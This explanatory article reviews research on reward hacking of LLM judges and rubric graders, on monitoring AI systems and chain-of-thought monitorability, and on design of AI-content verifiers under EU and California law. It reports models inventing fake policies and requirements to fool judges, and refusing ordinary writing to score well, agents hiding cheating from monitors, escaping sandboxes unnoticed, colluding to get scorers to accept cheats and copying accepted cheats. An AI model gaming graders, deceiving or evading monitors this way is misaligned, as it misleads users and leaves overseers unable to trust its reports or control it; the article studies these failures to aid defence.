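The researchers borrowed the design of the OpenAI study. Their "gold-standard judge" was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and it scored answers from 0 to 9. They used those scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some gave a score immediately, and others, called reasoning judges, wrote an analysis first. Most of the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used each judge's scores to train small language models, and the gold-standard judge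 scored those models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 test answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge used for training | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
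| 8 billion, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judges in the third and fourth rows had almost identical agreement but led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement was among the failures. Every trained model ended up with nearly full marks from the judge used to train it. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting model, and none helped.

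A fixed test can miss these differences because it measures errors on ordinary answers, while training reinforces answers that the judge overrates. Suppose a judge badly overrates one answer in 10,000. A test with 738 answers would probably include none of these, but a training run with a million would produce about 100, and rewarding each one would make similar answers more likely.

### The model that learned to refuse

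The models' outputs undercut the apparent success of reasoning judges in the last two rows of the table. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The trained model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It made up the text of that policy and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold-standard judge took the policy to be real and gave the response 9 out of 9.

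Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy in all of them. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to get a high score. The researchers added warnings about this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. In creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter model won 89.6% of the time, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and mathematics questions, it won only 39.1% of the time.

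Liu and colleagues trained a second version with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. This version scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its outputs included invented requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements, which counted against the competing answer.

This result has limits. The two other small models the researchers trained did much worse on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But the judge used to train the first version had only 4 billion parameters, so training against a weak judge was enough to produce a model that could fool much stronger ones.

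The likely reason is that the reasoning judges imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning and picked up its blind spots, so outputs that fooled them also fooled it. The other judges had blind spots that the gold-standard judge didn't share, so its falling scores exposed the problem. The reasoning judges therefore produced a failure that the experiment's measure of quality could not detect. Any study that uses a model in place of people, including the OpenAI one, could miss failures in the same way.

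### Graders that work from a checklist

Many developers now give the grader a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each question, such as "lists at least three symptoms". The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. This should leave less room for error than asking how good an answer is overall.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much room for reward hacking remains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge from the previous experiment). Three leading models from different companies then checked the grading with the same rubrics.

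Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria that all three checkers rejected.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved. In larger models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rate started at about the same level and also rose, by about 25 percentage points.

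Part of the rise might not be exploitation. Once a model stops improving, the grader's random mistakes account for a larger share of the new credit, even if the model has learned nothing about the grader. But random mistakes wouldn't raise the average score, and the weak grader's scores kept rising after those of the three checkers had leveled off. Results on HealthBench, which used a separate grader, showed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

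The strong grader made the same kinds of errors, but about one seventh as many. Both graders gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it was only on the right topic. In a separate comparison, the strong grader agreed with human experts about as well as the three checkers did, so some of its apparent errors may be cases where it was right and the checkers were wrong.

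### What an incomplete rubric leaves open

A stronger grader cannot penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained using the strong grader. The three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

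| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of presentation. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults such as false statements. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it could be wrong or long-winded. The model's answers nearly tripled in length during training. They contained more claims, and more of those claims were false.

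This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't train a model on rubrics that gave more weight to faults. The judges' instructions may also have exaggerated the decline. Judges had to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it directly penalizes the habit that the rubrics had encouraged.

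The strong grader still helped. With it, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

### The quiz score that jumped from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports a case of reward hacking found by accident, whereas the previous experiments set out to study it. Su's team was training four small models on four mixtures of tasks, 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. After about 400 steps, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a different question set also judged by GPT-4o, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

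The model hadn't learned the answers. Su checked its responses to 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of them correct, but only 6.7% of all the responses contained the reference answer. About 85% of the "correct" verdicts were false, which is roughly 40 out of 47. (Su's summary says that 6.7% of the "correct" responses contained the answer, but the detailed figures put that share at about 15%. Su doesn't explain why the judged score in this sample was so much lower than 95%.)

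The responses had become longer and full of headings, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context". To test whether this formatting was misleading the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the original model's responses in a similar style without changing the answers. Their judged accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, which suggests that the judge favors tidy formatting. But GPT-4o may have corrected some answers while reformatting, and Su doesn't report how many responses contained the reference answer afterwards.

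The judge's errors were also consistent. When GPT-4o graded the same responses five times, it marked between 32% and 34% of them correct each time, so averaging repeated verdicts from one judge would not have helped. Su's team later switched to much shorter grading instructions and has not seen the problem again in many further runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the old instructions had caused the problem in only one of 16 runs.

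### Detecting the problem without a perfect grader

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) presents a systematic version of Su's simple reformatting test. An evaluator stress test makes controlled changes to an output and checks how the score responds. If changing only the layout moves the score, a high score may not reflect quality. The method also checks that the changes preserve the meaning.

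On 1,200 language-model outputs that people had labeled, about a quarter of the test's flags were false alarms (74.2% precision), and it missed about a fifth of the real cases (78.6% recall). When Akter and colleagues used the test to make corrections during training, people preferred the resulting model's answers 8.3 percentage points more often.

As with flags on essays, precision would be lower where gaming is rare. If half of the labeled outputs were cases of gaming, the reported figures imply a false positive rate of about 27%. At that rate, if only 5% of outputs involved gaming, just 13% of the flags would be correct. The test seems better suited to warning a developer that a training run has gone wrong than to judging individual answers.

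Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for more traditional reinforcement learning, such as video games and simulated robots. Those figures deserve less weight because an earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives the same two numbers for a different method that combined six detectors. It is unclear which method the figures describe.

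Developers can also look for changes over the course of training. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that compared early outputs with late ones, without access to the unbiased scores. It detected the exploitation in all six affected runs, and its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler programs that examined outputs one step at a time missed three of the six.

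Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, the likelihood stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores. The weak grader's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

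### Is this deception?

Liu and colleagues write that their model did well on the benchmark by "deceiving other LLM-judges". "Deceiving" is a fair description of the effect, because false statements in the outputs led the judges to give wrong verdicts. But the word can also imply that the model meant to mislead them, which the experiment doesn't show. Training made high-scoring text more likely, and that could produce an invented policy whether or not the model represented anything about the judge. The trained models also answered directly, so they left no written reasoning to examine.

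*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, reserves the word "deception" for strategically concealing a behavior or how a result came about, and separates it from gaming a grader through length or formatting. In its example, an AI agent playing Wordle reads the answer from a file, then makes up plausible guesses so that it seems to have worked the answer out. By that definition, Su's headings and bullet points are not deception. The invented policy is harder to classify because it is plainly false but doesn't show strategic concealment.

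Reward hacking can mislead people even if the model has no intent to deceive. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) argues that reward hacking exploits a metric during training and becomes deceptive later, when developers and users take the high score as a sign of ability. For example, someone who chose a creative-writing model by its Arena-Hard score could have ended up with one that refuses to write.

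It seems best to call such outputs deceptive when they mislead a grader, but to say that a model is deceiving someone only when there is evidence about its aims. Using an exploit only when it has signs that the grader will miss it would be evidence of this kind. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can actively manipulate a grader. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to move from exploiting surface features to manipulating the judge, and eventually to tampering with the tests.

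What a developer should do depends on whether the model aims to mislead the grader. If it only repeats what has scored well, correcting the grader's mistake and training further should remove the habit, but a model that aims to mislead may look for another mistake.

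## Monitors of AI systems and the effect of training on their verdicts

Monitors give developers a way to see what a model is doing when they suspect it of misleading its grader. Developers may also be tempted to train the model against the monitor by penalizing the misconduct it flags. But a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor doesn't flag.

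### What monitors read

A monitor can read an AI system's actions, its written reasoning or its internal activations. Actions include the commands a system runs and the files it changes. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that many models produce before they act or answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one leading model reviews another's actions and reasoning.

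Activations are the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. People can't read them directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activation accompany misconduct.

An AI system causes harm through its actions, but the actions don't always show their purpose. A system that deletes a test file could be tidying up or hiding a failure. Its written reasoning can show which, if that reasoning is honest.

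METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave agents a main task and a second task to complete without alerting a monitor. It set the monitors' thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. When the agent was GPT-5, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without access to its reasoning and 80% of the time with access.

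The gain was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors usually caught it anyway. The test used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. Most agents also behaved quite suspiciously, so a more careful agent could be much harder to catch. Monitors caught agents more often when the monitor was more capable, and less often when the agent was.

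### Observing a flag and penalizing it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains with an example why it matters how developers use a flag. Suppose a developer has 100 ideas for training an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend, but only ten work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer could run the test after training and discard the models that fail, or penalize failure during training.

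| Use of the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Penalize failure | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The second row covers the case where the test is easy to get around. A small change is enough to make any misaligned model pass, and training produces that change before the much larger one that would make the model aligned. The misaligned models stay misaligned, and the test no longer distinguishes them from aligned ones.

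A developer who discards failures would have to train five or six models on average to get one that passes, since only 18 of the 100 do. Discarding failures also works badly when the test is poor. The essay concedes that if 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

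The 10% in the second row is the more doubtful figure, because it assumes that the penalty never improves a model. Without a penalty, 81 misaligned models would fail the test. If the penalty made 40 of those aligned and taught the other 41 to pass, half of the passing models would be aligned, the same as with discarding. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise argues that training on such signals can produce the desired behavior but also partly rewards hidden misbehavior. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that essay, points out that ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment, so developers can only choose which signals to leave out of training.

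### Penalties and screening in practice

In a 2025 benchmark, researchers tested this by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a grading flaw that let it earn full marks without solving them. The model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers before training, and cheated in about 79% after training with no intervention.

The researchers then used a monitor in two ways. A penalty subtracted points from flagged answers. Screening removed flagged answers from training, so that the model learned nothing from them. They tried each method with four kinds of monitor and ran each setup three times:

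- **Ground truth:** a check of whether the code really solved the problem.
- **Degraded ground truth:** the same check with some verdicts deliberately reversed, to make it 90% or 70% accurate.
- **Probe:** a classifier that read the model's activations.
- **AI judge:** Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the answer.

With the ground-truth monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. In both cases the model also became better at programming than one trained without the flaw. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalizing the model based on its verdicts still eliminated cheating. With screening, the model learned to cheat in one of the probe's three runs. The AI judge was only about 50% accurate. Its penalty still gave some protection, but screening failed in two of three runs.

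Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in one of the 15 penalty runs and four of the 15 screening runs, a difference that chance could easily produce. Lower monitor accuracy clearly made the model worse at programming, especially under the penalty, but there was no significant relationship between accuracy and the amount of cheating.

Accuracy counts both missed cheating and honest work wrongly flagged as cheating. The AI judge caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating, so most of its mistakes were false positives. Its penalties discouraged cheating but also punished a lot of honest work.

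The catch rate and the size of the penalty together determine whether a model gains by cheating. In the one penalty run that failed badly, the monitor caught 90% of cheating. An undetected cheat earned 3.5 points, while a flagged one earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer in the right format. Cheating therefore earned 0.8 points on average, which made it the better choice on any problem the model couldn't solve. The penalty was 3 points and would have needed to exceed 3.33 to remove that advantage. If the monitor caught only half of the cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 6, and every honest answer flagged by mistake would lose just as much.

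These results favor penalties more than the essay's example suggests. A model can't get past a ground-truth monitor by making its code look better, so it can avoid the penalty only by doing honest work. The probe and the judge could in principle be fooled, but the model was small, the training was short, and the researchers had turned off its written reasoning. Even so, they saw some signs that the model had learned to exploit weaknesses in the monitors. In runs where cheating became established, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, though there were too few runs to establish the cause.

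Written reasoning seems to be more vulnerable. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites 2025 research in which heavily trained agents kept cheating but hid their intention once a monitor's verdict on their reasoning counted toward the reward.

### Why written reasoning can be monitored

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument for protecting the monitorability of written reasoning. It is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organizations.

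They give two reasons why reasoning can reveal misconduct. One is that models need to reason in writing to do hard tasks. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through the layers in one direction as the model produces each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long enough chain of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because models learn to write from human language.

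The other reason is that models often write out reasoning they don't need, out of habit, including plain statements of an intention to cheat. This is weaker protection, since a model could lose the habit without losing any ability. Dangerous actions that take little reasoning might also leave no trace in the text. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn against treating innocent-looking reasoning as strong evidence that a model is safe.

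Changes in training and design could make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers might directly reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive. Rewarding good-looking answers could affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. Much longer training on results alone could let the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, and new designs could let models do more of their reasoning without writing anything.

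Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes less informative. They would accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends standards for measuring monitorability.

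Developers have sometimes trained on models' written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that technical errors exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal, and that one of the errors went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI made a similar mistake and studied the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains how an average monitorability score could fail to reflect the damage. Suppose a model states a misaligned goal in 0.1% of its attempts, and the faulty grader marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop stating such goals and otherwise reason as before, so its score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought this unlikely.

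### How monitorable are current models?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most favorable evidence for monitors. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had an AI judge score reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). Expressed as percentages, five models scored 97–100% for legibility and 95–99% for coverage. The judge's scores dropped when the researchers scrambled the text or removed steps, so it wasn't giving everything high marks.

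Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers to hard problems, where models should need their reasoning most. They make clear that the test also doesn't cover models that try to evade a monitor.

A model that has learned to hide its cheating can also recover some monitorability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained such a model to write reasoning that says more about its answers, without using any monitor's verdicts. For each question, the model wrote several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. Apart from an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward was

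log (probability of the answer after its own reasoning / average probability of that answer after all the pieces of reasoning)

Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning, and an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and almost zero after the other three. The average is 20%, so the ratio is 4 and the reward is log 4. If all four pieces were the same bland paragraph, the ratio would be 1 and the reward would be zero. A second term discouraged the model from changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that it couldn't easily invent a private code.

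Before this training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, while its false positive rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone brought the catch rate to only 3.9%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the repaired model's cheating, but the result shows that developers can make reasoning more informative without teaching a model what a particular monitor detects.

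Other evidence from late 2026 is less encouraging. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what their reasoning contains. Better base models solved more problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up.

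*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it.

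AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. The models included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the least protected version of the sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

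### Agents that focus on the grader

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation scored them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents worked together for days to get the scorer to accept cheats.

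This fits the argument that tools attract attacks when people rely on them, except that here the attackers were the systems under test. Success was measured by the score, so the agents had reason to direct their effort at the scorer. However, an investigation of motives has to rely on records of what agents wrote and did, and those records can be wrong. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

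A grader's verdict can also encourage cheating without training. In November 2026, Vaid reported 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

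Vaid's results suggest that an accepted cheat both acts as permission and shows agents how to pass. Telling lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, without showing them a cheat, led 30 of 68 to cheat. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such message did. In another experiment, adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still used a method they knew the audit had rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway.

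The effect varied between models. Fourteen of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In later experiments, the same pattern appeared in the other OpenAI models tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

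## Design principles for verifiers that people will rely on

In Vaid's experiments, the automatic check did harm through what it displayed, because agents that saw an accepted cheat usually copied it. A verifier's designers can choose what it reports, who can query it, what evidence it uses and what happens after it fails. All of these choices involve trade-offs, and two laws now determine some of these choices for companies that offer generative AI.

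### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires these companies to mark their output in a machine-readable way so that others can detect that it is AI-generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market had until December 2. Young and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

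Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) led the drafting of the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which describes one way to comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

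The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also took effect on August 2. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) lists the act's first requirements as hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, an optional visible label, and a free public detection tool. Two weeks after the act took effect, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that some of those tools were missing. The state amended the law on September 30 through Senate Bill 1000. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), the amendment removed the threshold of one million monthly users, which brings in much smaller companies, and rewrote the duties on detection and provenance.

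### Claim little and abstain often

Young and colleagues worked out what a validator might find if an AI company signs a picture in its own data center, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a simplified copy of the picture. Minor edits barely change the fingerprint, so a database can match an edited copy to the original. Each check can pass, fail or return an error in several ways. They listed 60 combinations of results and found that only 20 justify high confidence that the file is exactly what the company signed. The table shows four examples.

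| Signed record in the file | Watermark | Fingerprint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and its hash matches | Not needed | Not needed | High |
| Missing | Leads to a record whose hash matches | Leads to a record whose hash matches | High |
| Missing | Leads to a record whose hash doesn't match | Leads to a record whose hash doesn't match | Low |
| Missing | Detected, but the database has no record | No match | None |

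All 20 high-confidence combinations include a signed record whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint can't replace that match, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

The Decoder article *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* says the researchers tested the 60 combinations, but they only listed possible outcomes. "Twenty out of 60" therefore doesn't mean that a third of pictures would pass. Most files today have no signed record or watermark.

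Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results. Weaker signals would go to forensic investigators, who can compare them with other evidence. This would prevent some false accusations, such as a bare "AI" label on a photograph with one retouched patch of pavement. But the tool would have nothing to report about most pictures, and people who want an answer may turn to a less reliable tool that always gives one.

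A content detector can't meet this standard, but it can be set to flag only the clearest cases. In the earlier example with 10,000 essays, 17% of the flagged students were innocent. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 90% to 60%. The detector then flags 300 AI essays and about ten honest ones, so only 3% of the flagged students are innocent, but it misses 200 AI essays instead of 50. The stricter threshold is probably worth the extra missed essays if a flag can lead to a penalty, but not if it only prompts a conversation.

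When a tool reports AI editing, Young and colleagues want it to show where the edits are and, if possible, include a thumbnail of the original. But a thumbnail could reveal a face that the photographer had blurred to protect a witness. WITNESS (2026) objected that a draft of the EU code didn't address privacy in its rules on signed records. The final version encourages companies to leave out privacy-sensitive information.

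The EU code also supports cautious reporting by requiring tools to state, where technically feasible, whether a result comes from a signed record, a watermark or an analysis of the content. Showing where AI changed a picture is optional.

Under a 2025 amendment to California's law, large platforms must let users inspect all provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, starting in January 2027. Young and colleagues warn that this could include ordinary camera metadata, which is unsigned and which anyone can edit. For example, someone could change the date on a genuine photograph of a current event to make it look old. However, the amendment says that a platform's own notices should cover data that "reliably indicates" a picture's origin, so a platform could leave unsigned data out of those notices.

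### What people infer from a missing label

If a verifier labels only some of the fakes, viewers may assume everything else is genuine. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked Americans which news headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, a second saw a "false" label on many of the false headlines, and a third also saw a "true" label on many of the true ones.

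| Group | Would share labeled false headlines | Would share unlabeled false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| "False" labels | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "False" and "true" labels | 13.7% | 26.9% |

In the second group, the label reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, but sharing of unlabeled false headlines rose by 6.4 points. If both effects stayed the same size, a fact-checker would have to label about a third of all false headlines before the labels reduced overall sharing of false headlines. The real break-even point could be lower, because people who rarely see a label may infer little from its absence.

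The effect doesn't always appear. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that warning labels on some headlines did not significantly change how accurate people thought the unlabeled ones were. Both experiments also tested labels about truth, whereas an AI label describes how an image was made. But the 2025 user study of AI labels found a similar problem with unlabeled AI images.

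The third group's results suggest that a verifier should mark genuine material as well as fakes, so that a missing label no longer implies approval. Signing photographs could have this effect, but viewers may then distrust real photographs that nobody signed. Young and colleagues expect this skepticism to grow as signing spreads, and suggest that tools may then need to display a notice such as "provenance cannot be asserted". The notice would at least let viewers distinguish photographs that were checked without result from those that were never checked, but researchers still need to test whether viewers understand it.

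### Link the watermark to the signed record

Signed records are easy to remove, and watermarks are less precise and open to forgery. Linking the two makes up for some of these weaknesses. A validator would work like this:

1. It looks for a signed record in the file. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, it stops there.
2. If the record is missing, it looks for a watermark, which contains an identification number.
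3. It uses the number to find a copy of the signed record in the company's database.
4. It computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in that record.

The last step, checking the hash, protects against forgery. If someone copies a watermark onto a different picture, the watermark's number leads to a genuine record, but the hash in that record doesn't match the picture. A tool that checked the watermark and the signed record separately couldn't distinguish this forgery from a genuine file whose record a website had removed, because in both cases it would find a valid watermark and no record.

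This design has a weakness because the hash has to match exactly. Social media platforms often compress pictures when they remove the records. The watermark may survive compression and lead to the right record, but the hash will no longer match, so the validator can't distinguish a compressed copy from one with a replaced face. An investigator could compare the picture with the stored original, but under the advice to show only high-confidence results, the public would see no result.

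Platforms could help by preserving the signed records. Starting in January 2027, California's 2025 amendment forbids large platforms from knowingly removing them where keeping them is technically feasible. The EU code only encourages platforms to keep them.

The EU code generally requires pictures, audio and video to carry two marks: a signed, time-stamped record and a hidden watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks C2PA is the only technology that meets the record requirements. But the code doesn't require the watermark to link back to the record, so a company could comply with two unconnected marks and lose the protection that the link provides against copied marks.

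Plain text can't carry a signed record, so the code accepts a watermark alone and requires one for passages longer than 200 tokens. Linking also does little against open-source generators, because users can switch the marking off. Under the code, companies should prohibit the removal of metadata marks in their terms of use, but developers of open-source models only have to mention this as good practice.

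According to The Decoder, Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley who didn't work on the Microsoft study, thinks its approach would make deceiving the public "significantly harder" if the whole industry adopted it, but he expects skilled attackers and governments to get around it. Microsoft made no binding commitment to follow the study's recommendations.

### Limit queries and withhold scores

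A forger can improve a fake much more easily if they can see the detector's scores. Suppose a fake picture needs five particular edits out of 20 to pass a detector, and adding any of the other 15 would make it fail. If the detector shows its score, the forger can test the edits one at a time and see which five lower it. If it shows only "real" or "fake", it returns "fake" for every edit tested alone, and there are 15,504 possible sets of five. Real attackers search more efficiently than by guessing blindly, but they still learn much less from each verdict than from a score.

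Young and colleagues recommend giving only trusted partners access to content detectors, limiting their queries, and withholding the detectors' scores. A query limit alone is weak protection if anyone can open an account. If each account can check ten pictures a day, a forger with 200 accounts could make 2,000 queries a day.

Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to find a detector's mistakes. Journalists could test Meta's tool and Gemini freely, which is how Reuters found that Meta's tool missed cropped images and Lead Stories found that Gemini repeated its first answer. If the scores are hidden, honest users also can't tell a borderline result from a clear one.

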